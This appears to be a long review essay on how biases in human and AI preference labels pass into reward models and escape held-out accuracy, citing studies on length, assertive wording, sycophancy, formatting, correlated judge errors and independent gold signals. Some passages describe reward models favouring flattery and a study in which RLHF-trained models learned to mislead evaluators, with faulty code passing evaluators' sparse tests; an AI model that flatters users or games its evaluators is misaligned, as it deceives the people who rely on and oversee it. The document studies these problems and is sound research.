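Test labels need not come from the same process as training labels. Test sets are relatively small, so a developer may be able to afford expert labels or several labels for each pair. This works if the extra care reduces the bias itself. If careful annotators wrongly chose the longer answer in 50 of the 300 pairs instead of 200, the length rule would score 75% and the perfect model 95%. But if the extra care only prevents slips of attention, the bias remains. Adding more annotators of the same sort helps little because their errors are correlated.

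A search for label errors that starts from disagreements between a model and the labels will tend to miss any error that the two share. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for mistakes in ten widely used test sets. For ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, they used a model's predictions to flag 5,440 of 50,000 labels as suspicious. Crowdworkers judged 2,916 of these to be wrong, which gives an overall error rate of about 6%. Experts then reviewed a sample, spending about 13 times as long on each image. They found fault with 16% of the labels that had not been flagged, though in more than half of these cases the given label was acceptable and another one fitted too. This suggests an overall error rate of about 20%.

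Shared instructions can also produce the same errors in annotators who otherwise differ. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) gave four AI models the same passages from 15,600 annual reports by American companies, and the same rules for identifying numerical limits imposed by lenders, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Gun then changed one rule for all four models, so that limits in attached loan documents counted as well as those in the body of the report. The share of reports marked as having a limit rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points for every model, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points.

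Gun also had other AI models read a sample of the reports in full. About one in twenty reports in which all four models had found no limit did contain one. Gun traced all 16 of these shared misses in the sample to the common rules, such as which passages the models saw or which kinds of clause the prompt asked for, rather than to models overlooking a clause in front of them. Hiring new annotators for a test set while keeping the old guidelines could leave the same kind of error.

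### Biases that a reward model can and cannot learn

A reward model can reproduce a bias only if the bias depends on the model's inputs. Ferrara and colleagues split each annotator's bias into the group average and that person's deviation from it. The average depends only on the prompt and the answer, so a reward model can represent it as part of its score. The deviations depend on who gave the label, which is not among the model's inputs. A reward model can therefore learn only the part of the bias that annotators share.

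A bias towards whichever answer appears first on the screen would act as noise in the training data of a reward model that scores each answer separately, provided that the order was random. Developers can use the same effect against other biases by restricting what the model reads. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) studies reward models that combine scores on a fixed list of criteria, and notes that they have less capacity to learn a bias that depends on information outside the list. This protection is incomplete. In the paper, one such model gave a positive weight to sycophancy, meaning flattery or undue agreement with the user, even though it was fitted to the preferences of an AI annotator following written principles that discouraged sycophancy.

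Ferrara and colleagues tested whether models pick up a readable bias by adding a signature to every answer in a public dataset and simulating 60 annotators, most of whom favoured answers signed with a woman's name. They trained a small language model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The policy's probability of signing with a woman's name rose from 50% to 96%. A method designed to handle disagreements between groups of annotators removed only 8% of this shift, because the groups did not disagree about these names.

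Real biases do not always carry over to the trained model so strongly. MultiPref's human annotators favoured longer answers about as strongly as answers with formatting such as headings and bullet points. After DPO training, the small model's answers were a third longer, at 384 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 289. But the share with formatting rose by only 3.5 percentage points, within the margin of error. Even if a reward model can represent a bias, training may make the policy act on it only weakly.

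### Whether the effect is large enough to matter

Accuracy, by definition, counts only agreement with the recorded labels. One can still object that this matters little when few labels are wrong, because A and T never differ by more than e.

Northcutt and colleagues' results support both sides. They compared 34 image classifiers on the ImageNet photographs for which reviewers had agreed on a different label. NASNet, a large model, ranked first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first. Part of this reversal was inevitable, because an answer that matches the wrong label cannot also match the corrected one. The researchers could not tell whether the large models had learned the errors from the training data or their designers had tuned them to the test labels. Correcting the labels barely changed the ranking on the whole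 test set, because these photographs made up only 2.9% of the set. If they had made up about 9%, ResNet-18 would have overtaken the larger ResNet-50.

Such reversals can happen more easily with preference labels. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project, annotators and researchers disagreed on 23% of pairs, although some of those disagreements may have been matters of taste.

### Breaking accuracy down by feature

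Developers can learn more by calculating accuracy separately for different kinds of pairs. The length rule agrees with the annotators on all 900 pairs where they chose the longer answer and on none of the 100 where they chose the shorter one. From those two figures, developers could tell that the model relied on length alone. Bias is harder to detect in the model that always makes the annotators' choice, which scores 100% on both groups while repeating all 200 of their errors.

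Ferrara and colleagues use a related measure, the difference in accuracy between pairs that differ in a feature and pairs that do not. On MultiPref, they counted two answers as different in length if one had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. After ordinary DPO training, the implicit reward of the small model was about 13 percentage points more accurate on such pairs than on the rest. Their own method cut the difference to 2 points or less. With another method, which penalises length directly, accuracy was 4 points lower on pairs that differed in length than on the rest, which they interpret as a bias towards short answers.

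These figures show that a model relies on length, but not whether that reliance is a mistake. A longer answer is sometimes better, so there is no natural amount of reliance to aim for, as Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge. Pairs with very unequal lengths may also differ more in quality, in which case even an unbiased model would predict preferences between them more accurately.

Comparing the model's reliance on a feature with the annotators' can also miss a shared bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) calculates how strongly surface features correlate with human preferences and with those of reward models, and finds that the models often exaggerate the human tendency. The comparison can reveal this exaggeration, but it would show no difference if a model had learned the annotators' bias at the same strength.

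### Contradictions as evidence without labels

We can sometimes detect an error without knowing the right answer. Someone who agrees both that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72 must be wrong about one of them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this idea to look for errors that two AI models share.

Gorbett and colleagues gave two models pairs of claims of which exactly one was true. If both models accept both claims, they have made the same error. The share of pairs where this happens, called the consistency floor, is a minimum for the rate at which both models accept a false claim. The models can also make a "shared flip", in which both accept the false claim and reject the true one. Their answers are then consistent, and without the correct labels, this error can't be distinguished from agreement on the truth. If both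 models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one, the floor is 6%, although the actual rate is 10%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on five datasets, though only four had suitable pairs of claims. They read each model's verdict both from the probability it gave to answering "Yes" and from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. With the "Yes" probabilities, the floor accounted for 71% to 98% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset. Much of this came from a general tendency to say yes, and adjusting for that tendency lowered the range to 30% to 78%. For the probes, the range was 5% to 77%. In the worst case, 73% of the shared errors were shared flips.

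On three of the datasets, the measured share of false claims among those that both models in a pair accepted was typically between 8% and 37%, using the adjusted "Yes" probabilities. The floor computed without labels was only 2% to 11%.

The study also bears on how much an independent second opinion is worth. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

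p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two models with error rates of 10% and 5% would both accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors were independent, and 5% if their errors overlapped completely. The same formula gives b in the held-out accuracy formula, with m and e as the two error rates. The length rule's errors have a correlation of 0.76 with the annotators' errors, the highest that their error rates allow.

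Pairing models from different developers lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe the share rose slightly. Using probes instead of "Yes" probabilities reduced the share from 13.3% to 9.1%. Nearly all of that reduction came from the probes' greater accuracy, as their errors were at least as correlated as those of the "Yes" probabilities.

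Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to pick out the false claims among those that two models accepted. Given one false claim and one true one, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This fell to about 65% on datasets it had not seen in training. A simpler method ranked claims as more suspicious the closer the less confident probe was to undecided. It needed no labels beyond those used to train the probes, and ranked the claims correctly 71% to 77% of the time. These methods can help reviewers decide what to check first, but reviewers still need a way to find out which claims are true.

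The floor also depends on well-made pairs. If both claims in a pair are true, two models that accept them have made no error. The floor detects less when the models are more consistent, even if they are often wrong. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no analysis of unlabelled verdicts can determine the rate of shared flips.

Checking preference labels for contradictions has a serious limitation, because a biased annotator can be consistent. Showing an annotator the same two answers in the opposite order can expose a bias towards the answer shown first, but someone who always prefers the longer answer will choose it both times. That person will also never prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, because answers can always be ordered by length. A reward model that gives each answer a single score cannot produce either kind of contradiction, however biased it is.

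## Biases found in annotators and in reward models

The second premise, that annotators make errors which depend on features such as length, needs evidence. Researchers have often found that reward models give high scores to long, confident or flattering answers, but this has two possible causes. The annotators may have been biased, so the model learned from wrong labels. Or longer answers may have won slightly more often because they were better, and the model exaggerated this weak correlation. Only the first cause confirms the premise, because the second is a fault of the model that can arise even if every label is correct.

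Researchers can distinguish annotators' biases from a reward model's by changing one feature of an answer and checking whether people's choices change as much as the model's. Most of the studies below did only part of this.

### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three datasets with different kinds of label. In WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, people chose between answers. In Stack, the preferred answer was the one with more upvotes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. In RLCD, a language model wrote one answer to be good and the other to be bad, so nobody compared them.

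| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always picking the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Held-out accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The last row is an average over sets of eight answers to the same prompt. Only the WebGPT column concerns human annotators. They chose the longer answer just 55.7% of the time, and the longer answer may have been better that often. The reward model's scores followed length much more closely. Singhal and colleagues tracked individual pairs through training and found that in most of the model's confident mistakes, it scored the longer answer higher when the label favored the shorter one. They attribute the length bias mainly to the reward models, which they describe as easily influenced by a modest imbalance in the data.

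They also tried to remove the bias, in one attempt by balancing the training data so that longer answers stopped winning more often than shorter ones. Held-out accuracy fell on all three datasets, to 52.6%, 61.9% and 73.1%, so a developer choosing by held-out accuracy would have rejected the balanced model every time. Yet on Stack, a policy trained with the balanced model wrote much shorter answers than one trained with the standard model, and AI judges preferred the shorter answers 57% of the time.

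They also tried adding pairs in which an answer to the right prompt was preferred to an answer to a different prompt. On RLCD this lowered the correlation with length from 0.67 to 0.43, while held-out accuracy stayed at 80%. Two reward models can therefore get the same held-out score even though one relies on length much more than the other.

Later work found the problem in many more models. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimated the average score that each of 33 reward models gave to answers of a given length, then subtracted it from the score of every answer of about that length. Accuracy on RewardBench, a public test set, rose by 3.11 points on average, and changes for individual models ranged from −1.02 to +9.22. The correction assumes that longer answers are no better on average. The gain suggests that most of these models overvalued length, at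 least by RewardBench's labels, but it does not show whether they learned this from their annotators.

By 2026 some reward models had the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. For each question, a language model wrote a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model with no length bias would choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer was padded. The oldest model did no better than chance with the unpadded correct answers but usually chose the padded ones. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was padded.

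Fein and colleagues attribute this reversal to developers' efforts to remove the preference for long answers from the training data. A developer who filters the held-out pairs in the same way will not see the overcorrection in held-out accuracy. Developers also cannot assume that a length bias always favours the longer answer.

### Confident wording and factual errors

There is more direct evidence of a bias in human annotators for assertive writing. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers then marked whether each answer contained various kinds of error. The researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 answers themselves. Leaving out answers in which the model refused to help, the two groups found factual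 errors at these rates:

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the styles in the reverse order. They thought the assertive answers were the most accurate, while the researchers found the most errors in them. The cautious answers probably contained fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims.

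The researchers do not present their own labels as unbiased. The subset covered five styles, with roughly 60 answers each, so the 95% margin on the 24.6% figure is about ±11 points. Sampling error could therefore explain the difference between the researchers' figures for cautious and assertive answers, but not the crowdworkers' rate of 2.2%.

These crowdworkers were not careless. In an earlier part of the study, crowdworkers spotted over 97% of the answers that the researchers had deliberately paired with the wrong prompt, and agreed well on which answers contained factual errors. The instructions were to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60 pence for each pair of answers and typically made over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. Someone working at that speed may well have to judge answers by their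 tone.

Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers to report errors and rate quality rather than choose between answers, so their figures do not directly measure errors in preference labels. The quality ratings still suggest a similar bias, since they correlated at 0.68 with other crowdworkers' ratings of assertiveness, though better answers may also sound more assertive. In the earlier part of the study, factual errors lowered the overall rating much less than a refusal to answer did. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to give more weight to whether a question is answered than to whether the answer is true.

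Reward models penalise hedging. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five reward models they tested tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. Adding the hedge to the correct answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Labels from annotators like Hosking's could produce this pattern, but Fein and colleagues did not examine the models' training labels. Instructions can also push annotators the other way. For InstructGPT, OpenAI told annotators to reward epistemic humility.

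### Agreement with the user's views

Sycophancy is harder to measure than length, because agreeing with a user is often correct. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 human-labelled pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset published by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used the features to predict the annotators' choices:

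P(annotator prefers a to b) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer a has more of the feature, −1 if answer b has more, and 0 if both have the same amount. The weight α measures how much the feature matters when the other features stay the same.

No single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred. The study therefore suggests that annotators favor agreement with the user to some extent, even after accounting for truthfulness. This conclusion holds only if GPT-4 judged truthfulness well.

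This simple formula predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, and a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%. From held-out accuracy alone, a developer could hardly distinguish the reward model from the formula, which gives points for agreeing with the user.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, revisited the question using an AI grader to judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer supported it. The grader agreed with the majority of three researchers on 92% of 299 test examples. The team applied it to HH-RLHF, to Chatbot Arena's votes from ordinary users of a public website, and to Community Alignment's choices from annotators in five countries.

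The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset Sharma and colleagues had used, people favoured agreement more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral one was invalid, which looks less like flattery than the earlier result did. When the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, people in Chatbot Arena strongly preferred agreement, while those in Community Alignment slightly preferred responses that didn't agree. Whether annotators share this bias therefore depends on who they are and what developers ask of them.

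Bhattacharjee and colleagues also describe how sound labels could produce a sycophantic reward model. If most user claims in a dataset are valid, annotators will rightly choose supportive answers most of the time. The reward model may then learn to reward support in general, even for wrong claims.

### AI annotators

AI annotators share some of people's preferences, often in a stronger form. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared the formatting of preferred and rejected answers. In about 50,000 pairs that Chatbot Arena users judged, 7.6% of preferred answers contained bold text, compared with 4.5% of rejected ones. In about 170,000 pairs that GPT-4 judged for another benchmark, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, but people did not.

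The two sets contained different answers, so the annotators may not account for the whole difference. To isolate each feature, the team copied answers that had it and removed it from the copies, producing 200 pairs per feature. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with an emoji 86.75% and the one with a list 75.75%. People did not judge these pairs. The instructions also seem to matter, because GPT-4's labels showed weaker format biases in UltraFeedback, where it rated specific qualities such as truthfulness.

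Different models' errors overlap, which limits how well using several models can cancel out one model's quirks. In 2025 Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 language models. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, they found that on some benchmarks models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time.

The nine judges in the title came from seven companies and were equivalent to about two independent judges. In the main test, they read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with less than one expected for independent judges with the same error rates. Their majority vote was 72.0% accurate, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. The paper estimates that a majority vote of independent judges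 would have been about 94% accurate.

Preference labels gave a similar result. On 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, the nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge.

Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. In the main test, the average correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones, a smaller gap than *SynthAVE* found. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

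These figures show what could happen if a developer used one model to label training data and another to label test data. OpenAI's GPT-4o was wrong on 35.4% of the items and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 31.7%, and their errors had a correlation of 0.59. By the formula for shared errors given earlier, both were wrong on about 24% of items, compared with 11% if their errors had been independent. Claude would therefore also be wrong on more than two thirds of the items GPT-4o got wrong, although with three possible labels they would not always make the same mistake.

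The paper estimates that similar panels of people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. This comparison favors people because it treats the human majority as correct even where most people share a bias.

### Showing the same pairs to people and reward models

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) comes closest to separating the two causes because it tested both people and models on controlled pairs. It covered five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote an answer to each of 100 questions to exaggerate the feature. The exaggerated version was then rewritten to remove the feature. Both answers in a pair had therefore been rewritten, so that side effects of rewriting would not be mistaken for effects of the feature.

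Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers compared these decisions with the scores of four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. The reward models chose the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases and went against the human majority in 39.4%. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while the models clearly favoured them (+0.36).

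The results behind these averages differ widely between features. The reward models chose answers formatted as lists 89.5% of the time, people chose them about as often, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half. The reward models also chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but the two disagreed on about 40% of those pairs, so a model can match people's overall rate of choosing a feature while choosing it in different pairs than they do.

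The researchers also examined 2,500 pairs from the models' training data. When only one answer was formatted as a list, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time; when only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. For jargon, a slight imbalance in the labels became a strong preference in the models, which the people in the study did not share. This supports the second cause. For lists, people and models had much the same preference. If developers think lists add nothing to an answer, this is a bias the annotators share.

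To reduce the biases, the researchers trained the reward models further on pairs in which they had added an exaggerated feature to the rejected answer. The average gap between how often the models and people chose the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, which suggests that the training had few side effects but also means that the benchmark had barely reflected the bias.

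The study also tested three large commercial models as judges, and they chose the flattering answer in about 75% to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people. If a developer replaced human annotators with these judges, the exaggerated preference for flattery would be in the labels as well as in the model.

### Shortcuts learned from correct labels

Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* that a model can learn a bias even when every label is correct. They used pairs of answers to mathematics problems in which the preferred answer was correct and the other was wrong. In some of the training pairs, they lengthened the correct answer by adding a paraphrase of it. In a separate experiment, they made the correct answers more conversational and the wrong answers more formal. The labels remained correct, but the models could predict them from length or style without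 checking the mathematics.

The team varied the share of altered training pairs and used two test sets, one with unmodified pairs and one in which the bias was reversed, so the padded or conversational answer was the wrong one. They compared an ordinary reward model with Con-J, a language model trained to write out its reasons before naming the better answer, and with a version of Con-J that gave no reasons.

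The two versions of Con-J did about equally well on the unmodified pairs. On the reversed pairs, the version without reasons did significantly worse once more than 20% of the training pairs had the planted style, or more than 33% had the padding. Testing only on unmodified pairs would have missed this difference. When the team altered all the training pairs, every model reached over 99% accuracy on them, and the models would presumably have scored similarly high on a held-out set with the same alterations.

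Zhang and colleagues found that a very small amount of biased data can make a reward model favor lists. They trained a reward model on 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, after removing answers with lists, and it chose lists 51% of the time when everything else was equal. They then added about 100 pairs, or 0.14% of the data, in which an answer with a list beat the same answer without one. The model then chose lists 71.5% of the time. With about 500 such pairs, it chose them 77.5% of the time.

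If a held-out set had the same mix, pairs like those 500 would make up 0.7% of it. Getting them all right instead of all wrong would raise held-out accuracy by 0.7 points, well within the sampling error of most test sets.

Reward models also pick up features of a dataset that nobody planted. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same reward model on 25 overlapping parts of a dataset. Each pair was in the training data for 20 runs and held out of the other five. This let the researchers compare how well the model predicted the same choice when it had seen it in training and when it had not. They then used 84 features of the answers, and information about the users and chatbots, to explain the results.

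They did this for two datasets, Community Alignment and PRISM, in which about 1,400 people had compared answers from 21 chatbots. In PRISM, the reward model's performance depended most on which chatbots had written the two answers. The reward model was not given their names, but it learned to recognise their styles and favour the chatbots that people usually liked. On unseen pairs, it did much worse when someone had preferred the answer from the less popular chatbot. The researchers also found that it relied too much on length and on whether an answer complied with the request.

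People may have had good reason to prefer one chatbot over another, since some chatbots are better. But the reward model applied that preference to pairs where it did not hold, so this result mostly supports the second cause. A held-out set from PRISM contains answers from the same 21 chatbots, so recognising them helps the model there. This would not help with answers from a new chatbot that copied the style of a popular one. Fein and colleagues also report that current reward models score answers partly by how closely they resemble the styles of particular language models.

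### Why held-out accuracy can miss both causes

The studies differ in which cause they support:

| Study | Main finding | Cause it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues | Crowdworkers overlook factual errors in assertive answers | Annotators' bias |
| Sharma and colleagues | Agreement with the user helps to predict annotators' choices | Annotators' bias, if GPT-4 judged truthfulness well |
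| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | The preference for agreement is weak overall and varies by dataset | Annotators' bias in Chatbot Arena, little elsewhere |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | AI judges make many of the same errors | Annotators' bias, where AI models supply the labels |
| *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* | People and reward models both favour lists, but only the models favour jargon and vagueness | Annotators' bias for lists, exaggeration for jargon and vagueness |
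| Singhal and colleagues | Scores follow length much more closely than the labels do | Mostly exaggeration |
| Ye and colleagues | Models learn a planted shortcut from correct labels | Exaggeration |
| Verhoeven and colleagues | Reward models learn which chatbots people usually prefer | Mostly exaggeration |
| Fein and colleagues | Current reward models penalise hedging, and several penalise length | Unclear, as the study did not test annotators |

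Held-out accuracy misses a bias that annotators share because the test labels contain it too. It can also miss a reward model's exaggeration of that bias, because relying too heavily on a feature can still raise accuracy, even though the model is then departing from the labels.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 correctly labelled pairs, and the longer answer is better in 70% of them. A reward model ranks 600 pairs correctly from their content but cannot do so for the other 400. If it chooses at random in those 400, it gets 200 right and scores 80% overall. If it chooses the longer answer instead, and the longer answer is also better in 70% of the 400, it gets 280 right and scores 88%. Choosing the longer answer therefore raises held-out accuracy, although the model would choose a padded answer over a concise one whenever it could not rank them by content. This habit would lower the score only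 if the test set had many pairs in which the longer answer is worse.

The two causes therefore need different tests. More accurate labels on ordinary pairs can reveal a bias in the annotators. They can't reveal the model's reliance on length in this example, because the labels are already perfect and relying on length still helps the model. Controlled pairs, or pairs that reverse the usual correlation, can reveal that reliance if their labels are free of the annotators' bias.

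## What makes a gold signal independent

Developers need labels from outside the annotation process to tell a shared bias from a correct preference. A gold signal is a source of labels that they treat as correct for a test, such as the answer key to a set of mathematics problems. Few gold signals are free of errors, but developers can still use an imperfect one to detect a shared bias if it is independent, meaning that its errors are unrelated to those of the annotators and of the reward model.

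### Why accuracy is not enough

In the earlier test set of 1,000 pairs, annotators wrongly chose the longer answer 200 times. A developer could relabel the set using either of two references. The first is 95% accurate, but all 50 of its errors fall among those 200 pairs. The second is 90% accurate, and its 100 errors are spread randomly across the whole set.

The developer uses each reference to compare two reward models. The first always agrees with the annotators, so its true accuracy is 80%. The second has no length bias and makes random errors on 12% of pairs.

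| Reward model | True accuracy | Score against the 95% reference (shares the bias) | Score against the 90% reference (independent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the annotators | 80% | 85.0% | 74.0% |
| No length bias | 88% | 84.2% | 80.4% |

The more accurate reference ranks the models in the wrong order because it counts the biased model as correct on 50 pairs where both that model and the reference are wrong. The independent reference ranks the models correctly. Its scores are too low, but the correction for independent errors, (A − e) / (1 − 2e), recovers the true accuracies of 80% and 88%.

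Random errors do shrink the measured gap between the models from 8 points to 6.4, so the developer needs about 56% more pairs to detect it with the same confidence.

A reference can also be independent of one bias and not of another. A panel of editors might ignore length but share the annotators' bias toward confident prose. Agreement rates cannot establish that a reference is independent, so the argument has to rest on how its labels were produced and whether whatever misled the annotators could have affected the reference too.

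### Known answers and program tests

A mathematics problem has a fixed answer before any language model responds, so the length or tone of a response can't influence the answer key. But something still has to compare the response with the key. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this step on 2,000 responses to reasoning questions, half of them correct and each checked by at least two people. A widely used matching program judged only 67% of the responses correctly, when guessing would give 50%. It did fairly well on numbers (85.6%) but hardly better than chance on answers in words (51.6%). The best AI judge, which could see the reference answer, was right 95.9% of the time. On a harder set of 1,000 responses, chosen because AI judges disagreed about them, no method did better than 87.9%.

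The choice of checker resembles the choice between the two references above. A matching program may reject a right answer because of unusual notation, but a persuasive explanation does not affect its result. An AI judge makes fewer errors, but it reads the whole response and may be more lenient when the response sounds confident. A developer can reduce this risk by showing the judge only the final answer.

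Program tests take almost no effort to run once someone has written them, but they miss the same errors as annotators if they check only what an annotator would check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), evaluators judging a program wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for it, while the benchmark supplied an average of 34 per problem. One faulty program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 27% of the benchmark's, so a gold signal built from a few simple tests would have approved it too.

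### Experts with time and sources

When no answer key exists, developers can pay people who know the subject, give them time and let them look things up. This should remove errors caused by haste.

QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens, has an answer key of this kind. Three to five people answered each question without a time limit and before the models under test had argued for any answer, so those arguments could not sway them. Experts who grade finished answers lack this protection. They may know more than ordinary annotators but still be impressed by the same polish, or follow guidelines with the same flaw. It helps if they work out the main facts before reading the models' answers.

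The main drawback is cost. Even hurried judgements cost Wen and colleagues $1.50 to $3 for three minutes on an answer and up to $9 for ten minutes on a program. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) hired clinicians, occupational coaches and relationship counsellors to write grading criteria and grade sample replies. To cover every message in the study, they trained a small language model to imitate the professionals. It distinguished safe from harmful advice 96% of the time, but gave the right grade on a five-point scale only 70% of the time. Labels extended in this way contain the model's errors as well as the experts'.

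### Later outcomes for the user

A user who rates a conversation as soon as it ends has to guess how well the advice will work, and the chatbot's words influence the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose collecting the rating after the outcome, which they call hindsight feedback. Because real outcomes are slow and sometimes harmful, they use a language model to simulate the outcomes. The simulation can be inaccurate, but they argue that its errors are independent of what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

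Researchers trained two versions of a shopping chatbot. An AI judge, standing in for a customer, labelled conversations for one version immediately and for the other after seeing the simulated outcome. They then tested both versions on 200 people. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

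| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Second rating | Regret rate | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% | −0.16 |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% | 0.43 |

True utility is −1 for a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. The regret rate is based on buyers' decisions to return the product. A developer who looked only at the first rating would have seen the two chatbots nearly tied, with the worse one slightly ahead.

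Ratings made in hindsight can still be wrong. People who bought nothing learned nothing more, so if the chatbot had wrongly put them off a suitable product, their second rating would not show it. The second rating is also still an opinion, and a pleasant manner could raise it as much as it raised the first.

The researchers in this experiment could reveal the outcome, a product specification, at once. In ordinary use, outcomes take longer and are harder to trace to one answer. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues built a browser extension that prompts users for a rating after a conversation and again when it detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel. Over two weeks, it recorded 182 conversations by eight people, who gave second ratings for 71. When they changed their trust rating for an answer, they mostly lowered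 it, often after checking other sources. Because it had only eight participants, the study is more a demonstration of the method than a measurement.

In a much larger trial for the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau and colleagues assigned 2,302 people to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The control group talked about hobbies, and the others discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, but their well-being was no better than the control group's. Well-being matters, and an answer's length or tone is unlikely to distort it directly. But it depends on so much besides one conversation that the trial could only compare groups of people. It could not show which of two answers was better, which is what a preference label records.

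### A stronger AI judge

Developers can get a label from a more capable AI model for a fraction of the cost of an expert's. More capable models usually make fewer errors, but they may still share the ones that remain. The nine judges described earlier came from seven companies but made many of the same mistakes, and Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different developers barely reduced the number of false claims that both accepted.

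Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, one based on Llama and one on Mistral, as stand-ins for true quality. On school mathematics problems, where they could check the answers, the two models' scores correlated at 0.42. When at least one of eight candidate answers was correct, the models ranked a correct one first 73% and 66% of the time. On open-ended prompts, the correlation was −0.21. Two scores that both tracked quality closely could not be negatively correlated, so at least one model tracked quality poorly on these prompts, but the scores alone could not show which.

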